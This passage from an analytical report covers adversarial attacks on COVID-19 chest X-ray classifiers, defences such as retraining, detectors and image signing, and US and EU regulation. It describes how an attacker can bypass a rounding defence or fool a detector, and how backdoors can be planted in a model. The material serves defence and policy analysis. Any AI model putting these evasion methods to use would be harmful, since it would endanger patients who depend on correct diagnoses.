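| Fast gradient sign | 2 | 39.1% | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 8 | 8.2% | 86.6% | 85.9% |
| PGD | 76 | 47.1% | 87.2% | 86.5% |

The PGD row makes these almost perfect results hard to believe. PGD's limit of 76 grey levels is much larger than the width of one of the new levels, so rounding cannot remove a change of that size. An attack that used this limit well should have ruined the accuracy, but PGD lowered it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. PGD also did much less damage to the undefended network than the basic iterative method did with a limit about a tenth as large.

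The attacks most likely failed because rounding turns a smooth scale into steps. A step is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero and the attack can't use it to choose how to change the image. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if there were none, then check which changes survive rounding. Tripathi and Mishra do not report trying this.

Rounding may not even weaken such an attack much. Suppose that each new level covers $w$ old ones, that the pixel values lie evenly within the levels, and that the attacker moves each pixel by $\epsilon$, which is smaller than $w$. A share $\epsilon/w$ of the pixels will cross into the next level, and each of these then moves by a full $w$. The average change is

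$$\frac{\epsilon}{w}\times w = \epsilon$$

which is the same as without rounding. Most pixels don't change at all, but the others change by more. For a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, the attack would move the score about as far as before.

### Detecting altered images

Software can try to detect a perturbed image and send it to a person instead of correcting it. One method adds a little random noise to the image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes unusually easily. Other detectors look for statistical differences between the image and ordinary X-rays.

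An attacker who knows about a detector of adversarial examples can search for a perturbation that fools both the detector and the classifier. Hirano and colleagues list several kinds of detector but caution that they do not easily detect adversarial examples.

False alarms limit how useful a detector is, even when the attacker knows nothing about it. Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary X-rays. For every real attack, staff would have to check about 100 wrongly flagged images. That might be acceptable where a radiologist is available, but most of XraySetu's users had none.

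### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial retraining can make a model less accurate on unaltered images, as the researchers who built the denoiser point out. To resist small perturbations, a model has to rely less on faint patterns, some of which may be real signs of disease. This could matter for COVID-19, whose signs on an X-ray are often subtle.

COVID-Net's accuracy on unaltered X-rays was 92.6% before retraining and about 90% afterwards. The difference amounts to only about six of the 231 test images and could be due to chance. If it is real, retraining causes about 26 extra errors per 1,000 patients whose X-rays are unaltered.

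Under the non-targeted attack at the 2% limit, retraining raised the accuracy from about 13% to about 78%. If an attacker perturbs a share $q$ of all X-rays, retraining reduces the total number of errors only when

$$65q > 2.6(1-q)$$

or when $q$ is more than about 4%. Nobody has confirmed a single attack on a clinical imaging model, so on this count the retrained model would probably have made more mistakes in practice. The calculation treats all errors as equal, though, and an attacker may choose the patients for whom a mistake does most harm.

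In 2025, Pramana and colleagues greatly improved a medical vision-language model's accuracy under attack through robust training, but their figures combine eight kinds of image. To judge any loss of accuracy on chest X-rays, a hospital would need results for those images alone, from the model with and without robust training, each tested with and without an attack.

Training a model against small pixel changes also doesn't guarantee that it will withstand other kinds of attack. For example, the diffusion attack by Pal, Narayanan and colleagues sets no limit on how much any pixel can change.

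### Protecting the images and checking the results

Hospitals can also make it harder for anyone to alter an image unnoticed by having the X-ray machine digitally sign each image. The machine computes a hash from the image file, which is a short code that changes if even one pixel changes, and signs it with a secret key. The classifier's software then uses a matching public key to check that the image is exactly the one the machine produced. An unsigned hash stored next to the image offers little protection, because an attacker who alters the image can compute a new hash.

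A digital signature would stop the attack that Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated, in which a device between the scanner and the PACS changed the images. It would also expose a swapped X-ray if it covered the patient's identity and the date. It wouldn't help if someone stole the key or altered the image before the machine signed it. Ordinary processing, such as adjusting the contrast, also breaks the signature, so the software has to check the signature before the image is processed.

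Signing images would have done little to protect XraySetu, or qXR in Mumbai's fever clinics, because both tools worked from phone photographs of X-rays. The phone could have signed the photograph, but the signature would not have shown that the photograph matched the original X-ray.

Encryption and access control keep outsiders away from the images, reports and software. They protect less against employees with legitimate access, though a log of who opened or changed each file might deter some of them. Limiting the number of images each user can submit would hinder attackers who learn from the model's outputs.

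A hospital can check the hash of the model file to make sure that nobody has replaced the version it tested. This check won't reveal a backdoor planted before the test. Regularly running the software on stored X-rays with known answers can also reveal a changed or faulty model, but not perturbed images or a backdoor triggered by a mark that the stored X-rays don't contain.

| Measure | Perturbed image | Swapped image | Edited report | Corrupted model |
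|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial retraining | Partly | No | No | No |
| Signature made by the X-ray machine | If altered after signing | If it covers identity and date | No | No |
| Encryption and access control | Mainly against outsiders | Mainly against outsiders | Mainly against outsiders | If corrupted after installation |
| Checking the model file's hash | No | No | No | If corrupted after testing |
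| Separate PCR or antigen test | Can correct the result | Can correct the result | Can correct the result | Can correct the result |

The separate test is the only measure in the table that works even when no one knows how the attack happened. It also corrects the software's ordinary mistakes, which were far more common than those caused by attacks.

Where swab tests were scarce, a clinic could have set some aside to test a random sample of the patients the software had cleared. It could then have estimated how many infections the software was missing, whether because of an attack or a shortcut. Running a second classifier on the same X-rays would have been cheaper but less reliable, because two models trained on similar images can share shortcuts, and a perturbation computed for one may also fool the other.

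## What regulators required before use, and what they require now

Developers could have run most of these tests in 2020, but few would have delayed a product to do so unless a regulator or customer insisted. Regulators were under pressure to ask for less evidence than usual because hospitals needed help quickly.

### Emergency rules in 2020

In the United States, software that reads X-rays for diagnosis is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell it. Most such software is in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The maker normally has to file a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after a section of the law, to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A significant change to the product can require another 510(k).

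On 23 April 2020, the FDA relaxed the requirement for changes to imaging systems in *Enforcement Policy for Imaging Systems During the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020). The FDA would not object to "limited modifications" that met urgent COVID-19 needs, provided they did not create an undue risk. The passage on software is on the website of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Relaxes Imaging Modification Rules During COVID-19* lists examples of software changes that would and would not create such a risk.

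| Changes the FDA would allow | Changes it discouraged |
|---|---|
| Outlining and measuring the lungs | Diagnosing or triaging COVID-19 on the software's own authority |
| Pointing out signs that occur in COVID-19 but also in other diseases, such as hazy patches on CT | Telling COVID-19 apart from other lung conditions |
| Measuring how a COVID-19 patient's lungs change during treatment | Claiming to predict outcomes or responses to treatment accurately |

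COVID-Net's main purpose, telling COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia, is in the right-hand column. A risk score used to decide who got a PCR test, as in Mumbai, would probably have been there too. The FDA therefore dealt with the danger of wrong answers mainly by limiting what companies could claim their software did. A company could sell a program that marked a hazy patch, as long as a doctor decided what had caused it.

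The FDA also recommended ways to validate and label the changes (Mezher, 2020, *FDA eases rules for imaging systems, fetal and maternal monitoring devices*). Neither Mezher nor Diagnostic Imaging mentions any request for evidence about manipulated images.

The policy covered only changes to existing products, so it did not help a company with an entirely new classifier. Such a company could apply for an emergency use authorisation, which the FDA can grant if a product may be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. That standard is lower than the usual one and doesn't specifically require a robustness test.

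Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a national authority can allow the sale of a device that has not gone through the usual assessment if this serves public health or patient safety. The EU brought that power into force in April 2020, although it postponed most of the regulation until May 2021. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, could also authorise exceptional use of a device without the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements. Neither power included a fixed test for manipulated inputs, and the authority handling the application decided what evidence was enough.

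The European directive that applied until May 2021 put much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class. Makers of software in that class could declare that they met the requirements without an outside assessment, so many companies in Europe would not have needed an exception.

India was only starting to regulate most medical software. From 1 April 2020, Indian law put nearly all medical devices, including software, under the drug regulator's control, but registration was voluntary for the first 18 months. Mumbai's clinics began using qXR just before that period and XraySetu launched during it, so neither tool is likely to have needed the regulator's approval for these uses, let alone a robustness test.

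### The plan to drop reviews permanently

In *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023), the FDA planned to keep the American emergency policy in effect until 7 November 2023, 180 days after the public health emergency ended on 11 May.

An earlier US proposal, later dropped, would have gone much further. On 15 January 2021, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, proposed to permanently exempt 83 types of class II device from 510(k) review. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that these included artificial intelligence and computer-aided detection software, such as programs that read CT scans of the lungs. The imaging societies ACR, RSNA and SIIM (2021) objected in their comments that HHS had mistaken the emergency policy for a general waiver.

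HHS had chosen the device types by counting reports of harm in an FDA database. If a type had no reports, or none serious enough, HHS concluded that review was unnecessary. The new administration withdrew the proposal that April. HHS and the FDA wrote in *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) that the proposal lacked adequate scientific support and that they had found no evidence that HHS had notified the FDA beforehand.

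They also restated the FDA's usual criteria for exempting a type of device. One is whether a change that made the device less safe would be obvious to users before it did any harm, or would add little to the risk. Image classifiers do badly on this criterion because a company could retrain one in a way that made it much easier to fool, and its users would see nothing wrong on ordinary X-rays.

### Binding duties in the United States

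In December 2022, Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section has applied since 29 March 2023 to anyone who asks the FDA to clear or approve a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. A classifier that runs in the cloud or on a hospital's network would almost certainly qualify.

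The company must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale, and a list of the product's software components. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. Failing to meet this last requirement is a prohibited act, so the FDA can do more than reject the application.

Device makers must also follow the FDA's quality rules. Since 2 February 2026, these have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires makers to validate their software and manage its risks. Neither section 524B nor ISO 13485 mentions adversarial perturbations. A company could reasonably conclude that both cover them, but it could also meet the wording with ordinary security measures such as passwords and encryption.

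### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced an earlier edition on 3 February, explains how the agency expects companies to meet section 524B. The recommendations are not binding, and a company may meet the law in another way. But Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out that companies have good reason to check their practices against them. FDA reviewers will have the recommendations in mind when they judge applications.

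The FDA asks companies for a threat model and a security risk assessment, and this explicitly applies to devices that use artificial intelligence. Companies should plan for the least secure network where they expect customers to use the product. For an X-ray classifier, that could be a network like the one in the hospital Mirsky and colleagues entered, which carried images without effective encryption.

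The amount of evidence should depend on the security risk. The FDA's example is a thermometer, which needs few safeguards if it works on its own but more if it is connected to other devices. The risk depends on how easily a device can be attacked as well as how much harm its software could do, and a device that could do serious harm may be harder to attack than a less critical one.

Ordinary security tests can easily miss an adversarial weakness. Testers often send a program damaged or random files to see whether it crashes, but a perturbed X-ray is a valid file that the classifier can process normally. Searching the code for known flaws doesn't help much either, because the weakness lies in the model's learned parameters.

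The FDA addressed attacks on models more directly in a draft guidance published on 7 January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The threats it covers include data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and model theft, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on FDA draft Guidance on Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* also lists model evasion, in which someone alters inputs to make a model give wrong answers. An adversarial perturbation is a form of evasion, and planting a backdoor through the training images is a form of data poisoning.

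The public could comment on the document until 7 April 2025. In October 2026, it was still a draft and its proposals were not requirements, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a company that advises device makers on security. The company also says that an application for an AI device is now expected to address evasion. Reviewers may ask about this, but even a final version of the document would only be a recommendation.

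### The EU's rule on adversarial examples

European device law now requires more outside scrutiny than it did in early 2020. Under the MDR, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A notified body, which is an independent organisation, must assess it before sale. The maker must follow the state of the art in information security and specify how to protect the software from unauthorised access. Like the American duties, these do not specifically mention adversarial examples.

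Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their output. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoned training data, corrupted pre-trained components and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". These categories cover the perturbations used on COVID-Net and the backdoors that Matsuo and Takemoto planted in it.

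The duty is much less precise than a robustness test because the article sets no size limit for perturbations, no list of attacks to try and no maximum acceptable success rate. Makers and notified bodies need technical standards to supply those details. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" could also cause disputes. It clearly covers an intruder in the PACS, but perhaps not a doctor who is authorised to submit an X-ray and alters it first to get a larger insurance payment. The separate duty to take measures against misleading inputs has no such restriction, so a maker would be unwise to ignore alterations by doctors.

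Most medical devices that use AI and need a notified body count as high-risk, but Article 15 doesn't apply to them yet. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the EU postponed the date in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same new date.

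Even then, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the AI Act's duties begin generally won't have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. A classifier launched in 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without ever coming under Article 15. The Omnibus clarified the scope of this grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

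The medical technology industry wanted the AI requirements to apply to its members only through device law. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), its trade association, MedTech Europe, complained that the exemption won by industrial AI did not cover medical devices. The industry's case is reasonable, because a company that has to prove the same thing under two laws may spend money on paperwork instead of testing. But device law has no equivalent of Article 15's wording on adversarial examples, so patients would lose that protection unless the EU added it to the MDR.

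In December 2025, the European Commission proposed putting requirements for AI into device law and making that law the main regime for medical AI, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*. The duty could change again before August 2028, depending on what the EU adopts.

### Whether to require the test in an emergency

Adversarial testing can be quick, which is the best argument for making it a condition of emergency use. Hirano and colleagues downloaded COVID-Net on 1 May 2020 and posted the first version of their results later that month. A developer who already had the model and the images could have run a basic test faster. Mistakes are also hardest to correct in an emergency, because other tests are scarce and staff are overworked.

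The best argument against it is the cost of delay. In the imaginary clinic with 1,000 patients a day and 200 PCR kits, using the software to choose whom to test raised the number of infections found from about 16 a day to 72. A successful attack brought it back down to 16. Each day of delay therefore costs the clinic as much as a day under attack, which is about 56 missed infections. If testing and repairing the model delay its use by $d$ days and prevent an average of $a$ days under attack, they are worthwhile only when

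$$56a > 56d$$

or simply when $a > d$. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that lasts 30 days. Testing would then prevent at most three days under attack on average, which would not justify a week's delay. The software's accuracy doesn't affect this comparison, since a less accurate tool has less benefit to lose in either case.

The calculation leaves out the harm of trusting a false result. A clinic under attack may send infected people home because it believes a false negative, which it couldn't do if it had no software. An attack can therefore do more damage than having no software. Even so, the figures support only a short test for attacks. The same clinic might accept a longer delay for external validation, because the software was much more likely to perform poorly on new patients than to be attacked.

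A regulator also has to decide whether a poor result should stop the tool from being used. Most undefended classifiers would fail a strict test, so requiring a pass could amount to a ban. A more practical rule would let a hospital use the software while the maker tested it, and give the maker a few weeks to publish the results. Until then, the hospital could use the software only to speed up care, never to justify refusing someone a PCR test. This would avoid most of the delay and limit the harm from false negatives, but a clinic with very few PCR kits would benefit less from the software.

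### Whether the duty should depend on the tool's role

The FDA's emergency policy and the MDR both base their requirements on the software's intended use. This makes sense because a wrong answer does less harm when a radiologist checks each report than when nobody does. Requiring the same evidence in both cases would burden the safer use without protecting many more patients.

But a product's role can change after the regulator approves it. A busy hospital could easily start using a second reader as a first reader without telling the manufacturer. The radiologist's check is also imperfect, as the experiments with wrong AI advice showed.

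Measuring a tool's robustness takes about the same work whatever its role, because the tester attacks the same model with the same images. It would be sensible to require the measurement for every tool that reads X-rays for diagnosis, and to set the passing result according to the tool's role. If a hospital later wanted to use a second reader for triage, it could check the existing result first.

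### Whether to publish the model

The best argument for publishing a model is that outside researchers can test it, as they did with COVID-Net. Hospitals can also check it on their own patients.

The argument for secrecy is that publishing a model helps attackers too and makes flaws harder to fix. A company can update a model it runs in the cloud, but it can't recall every copy that people have downloaded. Companies would also gain less from collecting expensive training data if a competitor could copy the finished model.

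A regulator could get most of the benefit of openness by requiring makers to give their models to an approved laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory would run white-box attacks and publish the results, but not the parameters. This would cost more than letting makers test their own models, and a laboratory with many companies' models would be an attractive target for thieves.

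### Who should test and who should pay for mistakes

The maker is the obvious first tester because it has the parameters, the training images and the engineers who can fix the model. But it also benefits from a good result, and an independent tester would have less reason to stop at a weak attack that makes the model look robust.

However, neither the maker nor a laboratory can test the hospital's network. The hospital decides who can alter images in the PACS, whether images are encrypted in transit and what doctors do with the result. It makes sense to hold the maker responsible for how easily the model can be fooled, and the hospital for how easily someone can get a perturbed image to the model. A doctor who follows a wrong result should be responsible only if a reasonable doctor would have noticed the mistake, which is unlikely when the X-ray looks normal and the software agrees.

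American companies may face penalties even if nobody attacks their products. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) connects section 524B with the False Claims Act, which allows the US government to recover money from companies that knowingly cause it to pay false claims. In July 2025, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken in. A company that told federal customers it had tested its model against attacks when it hadn't could face similar allegations, although Illumina's case did not involve a fooled classifier.

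The EU's new product liability rules cover harm to patients more directly. They apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and treat software as a product. If a defect and the actions of a third party, such as an attacker, together cause an injury, the maker remains liable to the injured person. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, which could be difficult while there is no agreed standard for how robust an X-ray classifier should be.

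### Whether to act before anyone has attacked

In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues compared the question with the early internet, whose designers left many problems for later. This let the network grow quickly, since nobody had to agree on solutions to problems that might never appear. It also left security weaknesses that were much harder to fix once millions of people depended on it.

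The strongest argument for waiting is that no attack on an imaging model in clinical use has yet been publicly confirmed. Retraining a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary X-rays, so an early duty to defend against them could harm more patients than it protected. Regulators might also choose a poor test and find it hard to change, while companies train their models to pass it. Money spent guarding against attacks would not be available for finding out why a tool did badly in a new hospital, a failure researchers have already observed.

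Acting early makes sense even if attacks are rare, because hospitals keep software for years and a weakness is cheaper to fix before hundreds of hospitals have installed the software. A lack of incident reports is also poor evidence of safety, as HHS and the FDA acknowledged when they withdrew the 2021 proposal.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggested storing a hash of each image at the moment of capture as a precaution. Neither this nor measuring robustness would affect a model's accuracy, so both are easier to justify before the first attack than requiring every model to be retrained. The hashes would also help a hospital recognise that attack if it came.

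### A COVID-19 triage tool submitted today

Suppose a company applies in October 2026 to sell a new COVID-19 triage tool in the United States and the EU. The software takes chest X-rays from the PACS, analyses them in the cloud and returns a high or low risk score while the patient waits for a PCR result. Staff give patients with high scores priority for isolation rooms.

In the United States, the company would first have to find the FDA device category that fits its tool. The category for triage software covers programs that alert a clinician to an urgent image while normal care continues for everyone. A tool that affects who gets an isolation room may not fit this category, so the company might have to use the De Novo procedure, in which the FDA classifies a new kind of device and sets requirements for it.

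If the tool did fit, the company would have to meet the category's binding special controls, which FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) quotes in part. The company would need to prove that the triage is effective and report how the software performs without a doctor. Its test images would have to include enough patients from each important group to give a reliable result for that group. The groups cover related diseases and differences in how hospitals take the images. Such testing could have exposed the problems that many of the 2020 classifiers had with images from new hospitals, but a company could meet these requirements without testing any altered images.

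| Rule | Binding in October 2026? | What the company would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| FDA special controls for triage software | Yes, if the tool fits the category | Accuracy overall and in important groups |
| Section 524B | Yes | Secure development, a plan for vulnerabilities and a list of software components |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | No | A threat model, risk assessment and security tests, or another way to meet the law |
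| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | No | Protection against evasion and poisoning, if the company follows the draft |
| EU MDR | Yes | Clinical evidence and information security, assessed by a notified body |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Not yet | Measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate |

In the EU, the tool would probably fall within the grace period if it launched before August 2028. However, the AI Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and Cuatrecasas gives 2 December 2027 as the date for that list. If authorities decided that the tool belonged there, Article 15 could apply eight months earlier, though the tool could still qualify for the grace period if it launched before then.

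The company could meet all the binding duties without testing its model on any perturbed X-rays. It might list evasion attacks in its threat model and address them with encryption and passwords, which would help against outsiders but not against an employee with access to the PACS. A reviewer at the FDA or the notified body could ask for more, but would have no legal pass mark for judging the answer.

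A backdoor could also go undetected. The company's list of software components would include the programs and libraries it used, but the company would not have to disclose how a public network it built its model on had been trained. Tests on ordinary X-rays would not find a hidden trigger. The company also would not have to measure how often doctors correct errors caused by an attack, because the performance tests cover only the tool's ordinary mistakes.

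Section 524B would matter more if researchers fooled the product after it went on sale, because the company would then need to follow its plan for dealing with vulnerabilities. The repair might be to retrain the model. Retraining can change the tool's accuracy on every patient, so the company might need a new FDA review before releasing the repaired version. It could avoid some of that delay if the FDA had agreed in advance to an optional plan for retraining and retesting the model. Until the new version arrived, hospitals would have to decide whether to switch the tool off or keep using it with a known weakness.
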